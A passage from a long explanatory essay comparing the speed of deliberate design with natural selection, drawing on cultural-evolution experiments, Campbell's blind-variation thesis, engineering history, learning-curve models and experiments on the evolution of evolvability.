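Rising understanding could still be a result of better wheels rather than their cause. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The quality of written theories rose over the first four positions in the chains and correlated with wheel speed, but scores on the understanding test were unrelated to either. They concluded that building wheels trains a different skill from comparing pictures of them, and that the experiment cannot settle how much understanding matters in the evolution of technology.

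Studies of working craftspeople avoid some of these problems. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary in *Current Biology*, discusses a study of what Hadza hunters in Tanzania understand about their bows. The results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding", though its makers may still understand a good deal about how it works.

People's ideas about what will work can also hold a tradition back. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment where 480 people fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was one cheap blue nutrient per plant. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to the flowers, mixing red and blue for purple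 ones. Matching cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly. Both groups usually copied the highest scorer available, but people with coloured plants tried fewer different solutions, so there were fewer to select from. Selective copying therefore relies on people trying a wide enough range of solutions, and what they try depends on what they expect to work.

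### What science and writing change

Hardly anyone disputes that designers start from inherited knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) calls it undeniable that people survive partly through know-how that builds on others' discoveries, and the psychologists whom Boyd and colleagues criticise agree that knowledge accumulates. The dispute is over whether an individual's foresight adds much to that knowledge. Boyd and colleagues leave this partly open, writing that nobody knows how well people understand the technologies they depend on. They suggest that a limited understanding might make useful changes more common, while copying the successful accounts for the rest of the improvement.

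Franklin's crew and the Polar Inuit show that intelligence achieves little without the right cultural inheritance. They don't show that inheritance achieves much without intelligence. If design needs both, neither can be credited with a separate share of the result, but we can still ask which has grown. Boyd and colleagues note that technological change has sped up exponentially over most of the last thousand years. Boyd's father grew up in a town without telephones, cars or electric light, and his grandchildren carry computers in their pockets. Inborn intelligence can hardly have changed much in that time, so the acceleration must have come mainly from growth in what people inherit from one another and in the number of people adding to it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope and the economist Robin Hanson have applied similar arguments to AI.

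But the culture people now inherit includes foresight. A traditional bow pattern is reliable only for bows much like those that have already worked, whereas a builder can use the beam formula, which is also inherited, to size a joist from timber that nobody has cut yet. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the psychologist Heyes suggests that people may learn technical reasoning itself from their culture, as they learn to read. If so, a designer's foresight could come from culture and still be what makes the designer fast.

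People seem more likely to hand down explanations instead of recipes when the world changes quickly. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), 1,093 people played a fishing game and left advice for later players. When each bait kept catching the same fish, 96% of the final generation's messages mentioned bait and only 24% mentioned fish. When the baits changed every generation, 79% mentioned which fish to aim for, and most of those that mentioned bait explained what it caught instead of just recommending it. Those explanations were often out of date by the time the next player read them, and only the groups with stable baits improved. A law of mechanics does not go out of date when the design changes, because it holds for every wheel and beam.

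The theories in the Lille experiment were poor substitutes for such laws. Each was at most 340 characters long, its writer had tried the wheel only five times, and nobody checked it before the next student received it. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Scientists test one another's theories and discard many of them. An engineer who knew the mechanics could have calculated a good setting before rolling the wheel.

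*Making Cognitive Niches Explicit* criticises both sides of the wheel dispute for considering only what happens inside individual heads. Writing also helps preserve what people learn. Readers can search, annotate and correct a book, and they can learn from it after everyone who knew its contents has died. Without written instructions, the Polar Inuit had to wait 40 years for someone who could show them how to build a kayak.

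## The case that invention is also blind trial and selection

An engineer who knows mechanics can choose a good setting for a wheel without rolling it, but somebody first had to discover the mechanics. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people ultimately gain all such knowledge by trying things without knowing whether they will work and keeping the ones that do. On this view, foresight comes mostly from the results of earlier trials, and an inventor who goes beyond those results has to search much as natural selection does.

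### Campbell's argument

Campbell called the process blind variation and selective retention. It requires a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of preserving the ones selected. In moths, these are mutation, predation by birds and inheritance. An inventor might use hunches, tests and a notebook.

He argues that every real gain in knowledge needs this process. If an inventor knows in advance that an idea will work, the idea uses knowledge that somebody already has. If it goes beyond existing knowledge, nobody can know whether it will work, so the ideas that succeed start out as blind as the ones that fail. In a memorial issue of the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997), the historian Ed Constant restates this as an argument by elimination. Without blind variation, a new idea would have to come either from extrapolating what people already know, in which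 case it isn't wholly new, or from supernatural revelation.

A builder can use the beam formula to extrapolate the stiffness of a new joist, which nobody knew before. Campbell would say that the formula already contained the answer. That is fair, but much of design consists of calculating such answers from existing formulas, and his thesis explains little of that work. It better explains how the formula was discovered.

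Campbell called a search "blind" if nothing indicates beforehand which option will work, even if the search is systematic rather than random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring from left to right is searching blindly if nothing indicates which key fits.

### Cheaper substitutes for trials

People seldom search by physically trying everything, because they have easier substitutes for most trials. In *Without Miracles*, Cziko (1995) explains Campbell's account of these substitutes with the example of a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. He can feel his way along the walls, though he may fall down the stairs. A cane makes the same search faster and safer. A device that bounced infrared waves off the walls and turned the distances into musical tones would let him search the room without moving. Sight is a similar substitute, but a hostage who has just slipped off a blindfold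 still has to look around until a door comes into view.

Thought can replace still more trials. Someone who wants to fit a piano into a living room can imagine the sofa under the window, notice that the piano would then block the bookcase, and drop the plan without lifting anything. They can even do this from memory in the piano shop.

Campbell arranged these processes in a hierarchy of eleven levels, from genetic adaptation through perception, thought, imitation and language to science. One example near the bottom is the movement of the bacterium *E. coli*, which keeps swimming while food gets closer and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It has no memory of the directions that failed. The middle levels resemble Vinge's picture of people running simulations in their heads. Campbell added that each shortcut came from earlier blind trials, as the eye came from natural selection,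 and still contains blind trials of its own.

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had described behaviour that seems to count against this. Between 1913 and 1920, he gave chimpanzees on Tenerife problems such as reaching a banana with a stick. They often paused and then solved the problem in one continuous movement, which Köhler attributed to insight. Campbell thought the trials had taken place in the animal's head during the pause.

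A geometry puzzle of Köhler's makes this more plausible. A rectangle sits inside a quarter circle, with one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the curve, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal between the other two corners. It is as long as the radius, which is obvious once you draw the other diagonal. But Köhler wondered why anyone would draw that line before knowing what it would reveal. Cziko answers that the brain produces one way of seeing the figure after another until one helps. This is a guess about a process nobody can watch. Cziko concedes that Campbell did no psychological experiments on his theory and thought it very hard to test.

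Campbell accepted that most people's guesses are far from random. An experienced mechanic, for example, will not inspect the muffler when the engine won't start. Campbell thought such knowledge narrows the search but cannot explain how anyone finds a new solution among the remaining possibilities. It can also be wrong, as when astronomers looked only for systems in which everything revolved around the Earth.

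### How blind is a guess?

If knowledge can narrow a search, blindness must come in degrees. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, Campbell's most prolific defender, has tried to measure it. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the initial probability that the person will come up with the idea.
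- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person already knows about its usefulness.

The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the idea. When *v* is close to 1, a rational person will think of useful ideas first and leave useless ones alone, so *p* rises with *u*. As *v* falls, this link weakens, until a useful idea is no more likely to come up than a useless one. When James Watson worked out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to fit, so *v* was about 0.25 for each.

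Simonton scores an idea using the probability that the person comes up with it at the outset (*p*), its usefulness (*u*), and how much the person already knows about its usefulness (*v*). He defines how "sighted" the idea is as *p* × *u* × *v*, and how creative it is as (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). Using the standard formula to solve a quadratic equation scores 1 for sightedness and 0 for creativity. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind.

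A little knowledge can save an inventor many trials. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate materials works as a lamp filament. An inventor with no guidance, who never tests the same material twice, will need (1,000 + 1)/2 = 500.5 tests on average. If the inventor can use chemistry to correctly rule out 99% of the candidates, ten remain, and the average falls to (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 tests. That is 91 times fewer, even though the inventor still chooses blindly among the ten.

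Guidance saves far more tests when several parts have to be right together. If the lamp also needs the right gas and the right seal, and each of the three parts has 1,000 candidates, there are a billion combinations, and a blind search takes about 500 million tests on average. Ruling out 99% of the candidates for each part leaves 1,000 combinations, which take about 500 tests. That is a million times fewer, or six orders of magnitude, even though the inventor is still choosing blindly among the remaining combinations.

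The guidance also has to be reliable. Suppose the right filament is among the ten favoured materials only nine times out of ten, and the inventor otherwise has to search the other 990. The average number of tests then rises from 5.5 to 55.5, so a model that is wrong a tenth of the time loses about nine-tenths of its advantage.

### Trial and error in engineering

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, thought Campbell's account matched what engineers do when they work on something new. In his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, he compared an engineer doing research to a blind man tapping a cane along an unfamiliar street (reported in McCarty 2003, *the blind man's knowing*). The man has a purpose and uses his intelligence, but he learns what is ahead only by tapping.

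One of the cases Vincenti discussed in Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know* was the Britannia Bridge in Wales. In the late 1840s, Robert Stephenson had to carry a railway across the Menai Strait. British engineers thought a suspension bridge would be too flexible for trains, and an arch would have blocked the Royal Navy's masts. Stephenson decided to run the trains through wrought-iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. No theory covered such a structure. He and his colleagues ran tests and found that the main danger was the top of the tube buckling under compression, a problem nobody had studied.

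Engineers built only a few more bridges of this type, because it used too much iron and was hard to ventilate. But they used what they had learned about thin-walled structures to design cranes, ships' hulls and, eventually, aircraft. Stephenson had rejected the arch and the suspension bridge by reasoning, and needed trials only for the tube. Even then, the engineers didn't test tubes at random. Vincenti notes that they must have chosen in their heads what to test, and that historians cannot see how they chose.

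When choices like these go unrecorded, we may underestimate either the engineers' foresight or the number of bad ideas they had and forgot. The Victorian economist Stanley Jevons thought that great discoverers probably make more wrong guesses than other people and leave a record of no more than a hundredth of them.

Aircraft landing gear left a better record because manufacturers built the rival designs. In the 1930s, some designers made the wheels retract, while others, including Jack Northrop, left them down and put streamlined covers over them. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, which draws on Vincenti's research, designers took about a decade to agree that aircraft faster than 200 to 250 miles an hour should have retractable gear. Lienhard argues that Northrop's persistence was useful because it taught everyone the limits of fixed wheels. Leakage remained a problem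 until the rubber O-ring solved it in 1940. Niels Christensen had invented the O-ring through skilled work on car brakes, so its contribution to landing gear was about as blind as a mutation.

The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that new artifacts always develop from earlier ones, even when they look revolutionary. Barbed wire, for example, imitated the thorny hedges that American farmers had planted to keep cattle in. Ziman (1996) points out in *The industrial evolution* that museums can arrange bicycles, stone axes and fossil horses in similar sequences of gradual change.

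This kind of continuity is weak evidence that invention is blind. A designer with excellent foresight would also have good reason to start from something that already works, because a model is usually most reliable for designs close to ones people have tested.

### Random changes and falling costs

In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. A typical figure is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) used a mathematical model to show that blind trial and error can produce this pattern.

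Their imaginary technology consists of parts, each with its own cost. At each step, the model picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and for every part that depends on it. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the change stays. Otherwise everything goes back to how it was. After many attempts, the total cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γd*))

Here *t* is the number of attempts, *d* is the number of parts each change affects, including the part being changed, and *γ* (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part.

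In the simplest case, there is one part, and each attempt gives it a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten will beat it, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. At 0.05, only one attempt in twenty succeeds, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last. When a change affects three parts, all three new costs have to be low at the same time, so halving their total cost makes the next success eight times less likely.

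Interdependence therefore greatly increases the number of attempts needed. Cutting costs to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts when *γd* = 1, and a thousand times as many when *γd* = 3, which gives roughly the typical 20% fall in cost per doubling. The long-run rate depends on how the parts are connected, not on how many there are. If one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional large jumps.

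McNerney and colleagues show cost curves for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors that roughly follow power laws. But these curves don't prove that engineers search blindly. The inventors in the model ignore everything they know, and McNerney and colleagues write that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better". They also treat *γ* as partly a measure of how effective inventors are, and nobody has a good way to measure *γ* separately. A match with the typical 20% is therefore weak evidence of how much the inventors knew.

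Engineers could even use foresight without changing the slope of the curve. Suppose they calculate the costs of 100 random designs on paper and build only the cheapest. Each design they build is then equivalent to 100 blind attempts, so costs are lower at every point on the curve but still fall by the same percentage with each doubling.

The curves may also have another cause. Since nobody counts attempts, researchers usually use total production as a stand-in. If production grows and costs fall by steady percentages each year, for whatever reason, cost plotted against production also follows a power law. Steady yearly progress is common, according to *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, though the rate varies widely between technologies.

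*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes models of this type for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) says they explain power laws in repeated attempts, but not why some of those who keep trying improve while others stagnate. Still, the model shows that falling costs don't prove foresight, since blind search can lower costs in the same way given enough attempts.

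### Is directed thinking still blind?

Critics have long objected that inventors direct their guesses. Mokyr (1997), in *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology*, cites the economist Edith Penrose, who pointed out in 1952 that innovation is a conscious effort while mutation is random. The philosopher Paul Thagard later argued similarly that scientists form hypotheses to explain particular facts, whereas mutations don't arise to solve an organism's problems.

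Campbell replied that people can direct their guesses only by using knowledge from earlier trials. This explains where the direction comes from but doesn't dispute that it exists. The direction's effect on speed depends on how many trials it saves.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner pressed the objection further in 2010. An inventor's problem influences which ideas come to mind, whereas soot did not cause the mutation that made the moths black. Kronfeldner argued that defenders could adopt a weaker meaning of "blind", in which nobody has established that the idea will work, but that this would make the thesis trivial. Simonton replies that an idea can be both guided and blind, and his formulas allow for this. At this point the two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about the word "blind".

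In 2021, Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, accepted that people direct cultural variation in various ways. He argued that culture still evolves, although it may change differently from genes. If so, the cultural account doesn't need Campbell's thesis, because bowyers can copy the best bows whether the improvements began as accidents or as good ideas.

Gabora (2013) raises a different objection, based on Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next, so the sketches never competed under the same standards. Simonton's theory allows people to try ideas one after another, but that doesn't explain the changing standards. This is less of a problem in engineering, where a bridge has to hold up the train no matter what the designer learned while designing it.

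Another objection is that the thesis is true by definition. Simonton's definition of creativity requires an idea's usefulness to come as a surprise, so creative ideas have to be partly blind, and he admits that this looks like a tautology. Cziko grants that nothing could disprove some versions of Campbell's thesis. Both think it can also make predictions. Cziko predicts that wherever something comes to fit its surroundings better, researchers will find mechanisms of variation, selection and retention. Immunologists found them in the immune system, which makes many different antibodies and then makes more of those that bind to an invader.

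Several studies, however, have challenged Simonton's best-known prediction, that the share of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many the person produces. We might expect this pattern if creators cannot tell which of their works will succeed. Simonton now says it was misleading to extend Campbell's theory from single thoughts to finished works. This change protects the theory from the studies' findings but removes one of its clearer tests.

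### What the thesis implies about speed

Campbell's thesis sets no limit on the speed of design. A trial in thought takes far less time than one in which moths survive or die. Designers can also choose more promising trials, and the two advantages multiply. If an inventor needs a hundredth as many trials and each takes a tenth as long, the search takes a thousandth of the time. Someone could therefore accept Campbell's thesis and still believe that design is many orders of magnitude faster than natural selection.

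The thesis does suggest that this lead will be uneven. The beam formula replaces nearly all the trials for an ordinary floor, but Stephenson knew only enough to arrive at the idea of a tube. A more knowledgeable engineer could have gone further before testing anything, and might have predicted the buckling, but would still have had to test a piece of iron under load at some point.

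## The case that evolution becomes better at evolving

Some biologists think populations get better at evolving, somewhat as an engineer who has learned why iron tubes buckle will choose better tests next time. Mutations are still accidents, but past selection has shaped the bodies and genomes they happen in, which affects how often they turn out to be useful. Biologists call a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. If evolvability has risen over time, a calculation that assumes mutations have always been equally likely to be useful underestimates how fast selection works.

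### Why a random change helps more in some organisms

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) begins with programmers' attempts to improve software and chip designs by random mutation, recombination and selection, which often failed. The method works only if random changes sometimes produce an improvement, which depends on how the program encodes the designs.

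Suppose a program evolves walking robots. If the code stores the length of each leg separately, nearly every mutation makes the robot limp. If one number sets the length of all the legs, a mutation produces a taller or shorter robot that can still walk. The mutations are random in both cases. The student who spent half a semester evolving a simple circuit may have picked a bad encoding, which would make that story weaker evidence against blind search in general.

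In organisms, development decodes genes into traits. Wagner and Altenberg call the relation between the two the genotype–phenotype map. This map determines variability, which is the propensity to vary. They distinguish it from variation, the differences that already exist between individuals. Cloned sheep have almost no variation but as much variability as any other sheep.

They expected that maps that help evolution would be modular, meaning that each gene mostly affects traits serving a single function. A mutation that improves digestion is then less likely to harm the eyes. They also admitted that nobody yet knew enough to judge the competing models of how modularity arose.

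The beaks of Darwin's finches are a good example of modular development. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, point out that many different mutations can reshape a beak by changing the concentration of a single growth signal. The signal only triggers growth that the tissues can already carry out, much as muscles and skin grow to fit a longer leg bone. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who developed this idea, argue in *Evolvability* (1998) that the processes that make embryos robust also make them easier to change, because fewer mutations kill and more variants can accumulate.

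When a copying error duplicates a whole gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes. Most people can tell red fruit from green leaves because an ancestor of humans, apes and African and Asian monkeys acquired a second copy of the gene for one light-sensitive pigment, and the two copies came to encode pigments that respond to different wavelengths.

Recombination combines existing variants in new ways. The influenza virus that caused the 1968 pandemic got most of its genes from a human strain, which already spread well between people. The gene for its main surface protein came from a bird strain, and few people's immune systems recognised that protein.

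Mutation rates can also change. When the gut bacterium *E. coli* suffers heavy DNA damage, it makes extra copying enzymes that can get past the damaged letters but make more mistakes, so mutations become more common. This increase may be only a side effect of an emergency repair, since a cell that cannot copy its DNA will leave no offspring.

Finally, genes can move between lineages. In Japan in the 1950s, doctors found dysentery bacteria that resisted four drugs, and researchers discovered that other gut bacteria could pass on all four resistances together. So Yudkowsky's point about foxes and snake venom does not hold for bacteria, and for most of the history of life all organisms were microbes.

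Some of these mechanisms can also slow a population's evolution. Mobile DNA, like the piece that blackened the peppered moths, both helped and hindered the evolution of bacteria, according to *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* (Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues, 2021).

### Learning from past environments

Parter and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether a population's history can prepare it for goals it has never faced. They evolved logic circuits with four inputs and one output. One goal was to switch the output on if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. Every 20 generations, they changed part of the goal, for example by switching the output on if the first two inputs matched instead. Other populations evolved towards a fixed goal.

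Within a few thousand generations, the circuits that evolved under changing goals could adapt to each new goal with one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits from the fixed-goal populations needed about a dozen times as many generations when their goal changed. The changing goals had produced circuits with a separate part for each half of the problem, and a single mutation could flip one part without disturbing the other.

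The circuits also did well on some new goals. When Parter and colleagues replaced one part of the problem with a function new to both groups, the descendants of the changing-goal circuits took over in about 70% of head-to-head competitions. With randomly chosen goals, the two groups did equally well. Simulated RNA molecules adapted faster to new combinations of familiar parts, but had no significant advantage when one of the parts was new.

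The adaptable circuits usually used more gates than necessary. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits removed much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, connect results like these with learning theory, which explains how a system that makes small adjustments to past examples can do well on new ones. Part of this comparison is exact mathematics. In a population without sex, selection changes the share of each variant as follows:

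new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, has the same form as the equation for natural selection, with probabilities in place of population shares and the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness. If 10% of moths are black and they leave 1.5 times as many offspring as pale ones, their share in the next generation is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.90), or about 14%. If a detective thinks a suspect is 10% likely to be guilty, and then finds evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent, the detective should also raise that probability to about 14%.

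That formula covers variants that already exist. To explain which variants arise, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, compare networks of genes, which switch one another on and off, with artificial neural networks. A simple learning rule for neural networks, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the link between two units that are active together:

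change in link = rate × *x*₁ × *x*₂

Here *x* is +1 for a unit that is on and −1 for one that is off. Suppose selection favours organisms in which two particular genes are both on. A mutation that makes the first gene switch on the second helps to produce that combination, so it tends to spread. If selection instead favours one on and the other off, a mutation that makes the first suppress the second tends to spread. In simple models, selection therefore pushes each link in the direction given by Hebb's rule. A network trained with Hebb's rule can complete a familiar pattern from a fragment, and an evolved gene network can similarly produce a set of traits that were useful together in the past.

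The match depends on simplifications in the models, such as mutations that change one link by a small amount. For real embryos, whose genes interact in far messier ways, it is still largely an analogy. Watson and colleagues also extend the comparison to ecosystems, although they accept that ecosystems are not units of selection.

The formulas also leave out how long each update takes, so two processes can follow the same rule and still differ in speed by many orders of magnitude. A neural network can adjust all its links in a fraction of a second after one example, but a population has to wait for a mutation that alters a link and then for that mutation to spread.

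In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016), Watson suggests that if small steps are enough to produce an eye, evolution might deserve credit for finding the building blocks that make the problem look easy. The simulations give this some support, but only for problems that resemble earlier ones, since the circuits gained nothing on random goals.

### Can selection favour a future benefit?

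The biologists Paul Sniegowski, Helen Murphy and Michael Lynch doubt that evolvability is usually an adaptation. Draghi and Wagner (2008) report their objections and answer them with a model of development in which evolvability does evolve. One objection is that the features that help populations adapt may be by-products. For instance, modular development might have spread because it makes embryos more reliable. Kirschner and Gerhart partly agree, since they think selection for robust, flexible development may have produced evolvability as a by-product.

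The claim that evolution keeps getting better at evolving is weaker if evolvability is a by-product rather than an adaptation, because there is no particular reason to expect a by-product to keep improving. The distinction hardly matters for the speed of evolution today, since bacteria that swap resistance genes adapt quickly either way.

The other objection is that selection for future benefits is weak. In a sexual species, most of the mutations caused by a gene that raises the mutation rate will be harmful or do nothing. If one is helpful and sits on another chromosome, each generation has an even chance of separating it from the gene. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand copies of the helpful mutation will still be inherited along with the gene that caused it, while the mutation may need hundreds of generations to spread.

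In bacteria the two usually stay together. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes this in bacteria that infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. Strains with high mutation rates can spread because they carry useful mutations, such as ones that give antibiotic resistance, but over the longer term they accumulate damage and become worse at competing and colonising new places.

There is a similar dispute about a protein in yeast. In an altered form called a prion, it sometimes makes cells read past the normal end of a gene, which exposes hidden genetic differences. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Evolving evolvability*, discussed whether the prion evolved to make yeast more adaptable. *What is an evolutionary capacitor?* defends the idea by comparing it to hedging a bet, since a lineage can benefit from having a few members that differ from the rest in case conditions change.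 However, the prion is rare in wild yeast, so it is probably harmful most of the time.

*Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* gives clearer evidence that evolutionary potential can decide which lineage wins. Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four early clones from frozen samples of a long-running *E. coli* experiment. The two whose descendants later took over were initially significantly less fit than the two whose lineages died out. When the researchers repeated evolution many times from these clones, the eventual winners tended to overtake their rivals again. They had more potential for further improvement, though selection need not have produced that potential.

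In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (February 2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey tried to make selection produce them. They used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can evolve back and forth between two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of an unshaken vial, and the other makes no cellulose. The researchers required each lineage to switch repeatedly between the two forms. They restarted from a single colony each time so that the next change had to come from a new mutation. If a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving one. They ran four populations of eight lineages each for three years.

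One population died out. Two evolved faults in DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome by factors of 300 and 350. The fourth went through 80 switches and ended up with a very high mutation rate in one seven-letter sequence inside a gene that controls cellulose production.

Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence makes the cell misread everything after it. The gene stops working and the bacterium forms mats. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. The more repeats there are, the more often the copying machinery adds or drops one by mistake. With five extra copies, these mutations occurred about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor.

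The researchers then made the test harder for 32 lineages by cutting the population size by a factor of 30 and requiring a switch every day. All the lineages that made the first switch by dropping their extra copy died out because they could not switch back in time. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

This partly answers the objection about future benefits. The mutations that prepared the gene for rapid switching spread because each produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. These mutations also increased the gene's activity, which made it more prone to copying slips. The repeats then stayed with the mutations they caused because both were in the same gene.

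*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* presents the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. That is fair for this gene, but Barnett and colleagues enforced the competition between lineages themselves and call their set-up "contrived". They think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions when they have to keep escaping an immune system, and many such bacteria have repeats of this kind.

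The bacteria still had no foresight. The sequence mutates whether or not a switch would help at that moment. Selection in past environments had shaped which changes were likely, but the bacteria could not predict a third environment.

Other experiments have found different routes to evolvability. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2025), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues evolved self-copying computer programs in changing conditions. The programs evolved higher mutation rates, and their mutations became more likely to produce useful traits. The review that discusses the *Pseudomonas* work also describes fluorescent proteins that strong selection had made better at folding. These proteins could tolerate more mutations and evolved a new colour faster.

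Direct evidence is still limited. Before the *Pseudomonas* result, the biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was little experimental evidence that selection had made living things more evolvable. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) criticises physicists, chemists and geologists who announce new principles of evolution while ignoring decades of existing theory. That criticism does not apply to the *Pseudomonas* experiment, in which researchers traced more than 500 individual mutations.

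### How much faster?

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, one mutation rate rose 10,000-fold, but the share of switches to which lineages adapted successfully rose only from 74% to 90%. The vials held so many bacteria that a suitable mutant had usually appeared even at the old rate.

Mutation also accounts for only part of the time adaptation takes. In the earlier example of a population of a million, a particular mutation with a 3% advantage took almost 1,700 generations to arise and escape early extinction, and then about 921 to spread. If the mutation became 10,000 times more common, the first wait would almost disappear and many copies would start spreading at once, but the last copies of the old variant would still take a long time to disappear. The whole process would last about 650 generations, so this population would adapt only about four times faster.

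Parter and colleagues' dozenfold gain is about one order of magnitude, and it applied only to goals related to earlier ones. A gain of that size would matter compared with Vinge's "thousands", but would hardly be noticeable compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude in Kenyon's remark.

Evolvability can speed up evolution much more when a change would otherwise need several mutations at once. If two particular mutations each occur once in 100 million births, both will occur in the same newborn once in 10¹⁶. If a single mutation of the same rarity can make both changes, they will occur together 100 million times as often. Gene transfer can speed things up even more, as when a dysentery bacterium gains resistance to four drugs in one step. But some lineage had to evolve those resistances first, just as somebody had to develop the kayak before migrants could bring it to the Polar Inuit.

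The animals that evolved eyes and wings already had sex, duplicated genes and modular embryos. Estimates of their speed of evolution based on the fossil record therefore already include these savings, and adding them again would count them twice. Estimates like Yudkowsky's, which multiply a time per mutation by a number of steps, do need correcting for evolvability. Evolvability may also mean that an average over four billion years understates how fast animals evolve now, but no experiment has measured by how much.

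## Which quantity is being compared

The *Pseudomonas* bacteria came to mutate far more often in one gene, but they adapted successfully only somewhat more often. Either change could be used to measure how much faster they had become at evolving. This ambiguity is even more likely when people compare evolution with design, because they often measure the two in different units. Yudkowsky, for example, counts generations in his formulas for evolution but describes a programmer working for an afternoon.

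### Six meanings of "faster"

Someone who says that design is faster than natural selection may mean any of these:

- It produces more improvement per year.
- It produces more improvement per generation. For a designer, a generation is one round of building and testing.
- It produces more improvement per trial, where a trial is one organism that lives or dies, or one design that someone tests.
- It produces more improvement per bit of selection. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the best of eight candidates takes three bits.
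- It produces more improvement per unit of computation or energy.
- It ends up with better designs, however long that takes.

The four accounts compare different quantities. The case for foresight is mostly about the number of trials, since a programmer can learn from one crash what a population would learn only from many deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about redwoods and hard skin concerns final performance, and it would be just as strong if trees had evolved quickly. The cultural account is mostly about elapsed years. Perreault's estimate of how fast artifacts change, for instance, doesn't depend on how many attempts failed. Campbell's followers also count trials, but they include mental ones. Biologists who study evolvability care most about improvement per generation, because they think past selection has made useful mutations more common.

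These claims can all be true. A process can make a lot of progress per year because it runs a huge number of trials, even if each trial yields almost no information.

### Bacteria against an engineer

Suppose a laboratory keeps a culture at 100 million bacteria, which divide ten times a day. In a 30-day month, that makes 10⁸ × 10 × 30 = 3 × 10¹⁰ new cells, each a trial. An engineer who tests ten prototypes a day gets through 300. If the bacteria grow 1% faster by the end of the month and the engineer's product works 1% better, the comparison depends on what we divide the 1% by:

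| Unit | Used by the bacteria | Used by the engineer | Who gains more per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Generation or round | 300 | 30 | Engineer, by a factor of 10 |
| Trial | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 300 | Engineer, by a factor of 10⁸ |
| Joule of food | about 300 | about 3 × 10⁸ | Bacteria, by a factor of about 10⁶ |

The energy figures are rough. Growing one bacterium takes about a hundred-millionth of a joule of energy from sugar, so the culture uses a few dozen grains of sugar in the month, while the engineer eats around ten million joules of food a day. Counting the energy used by the incubator and the workshop would change the totals, perhaps by a lot.

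By keeping the best of ten prototypes each day, the engineer makes a choice worth log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or about 100 bits over the month. The number for the bacteria depends on how much selection can achieve in one generation, which we can work out using population genetics.

The factor of 10⁸ depends on what counts as a trial. A typical gut bacterium copies its genome without a mistake in roughly 999 of 1,000 divisions, so most of the 3 × 10¹⁰ cells are not new variants. If only new variants count, there were about 3 × 10⁷ bacterial trials. The engineer may also have used a simulation to screen 1,000 designs for each prototype, and counting those designs would bring the engineer's total to 300,000. Changing only what counts as a trial would then reduce the factor from 10⁸ to 100.

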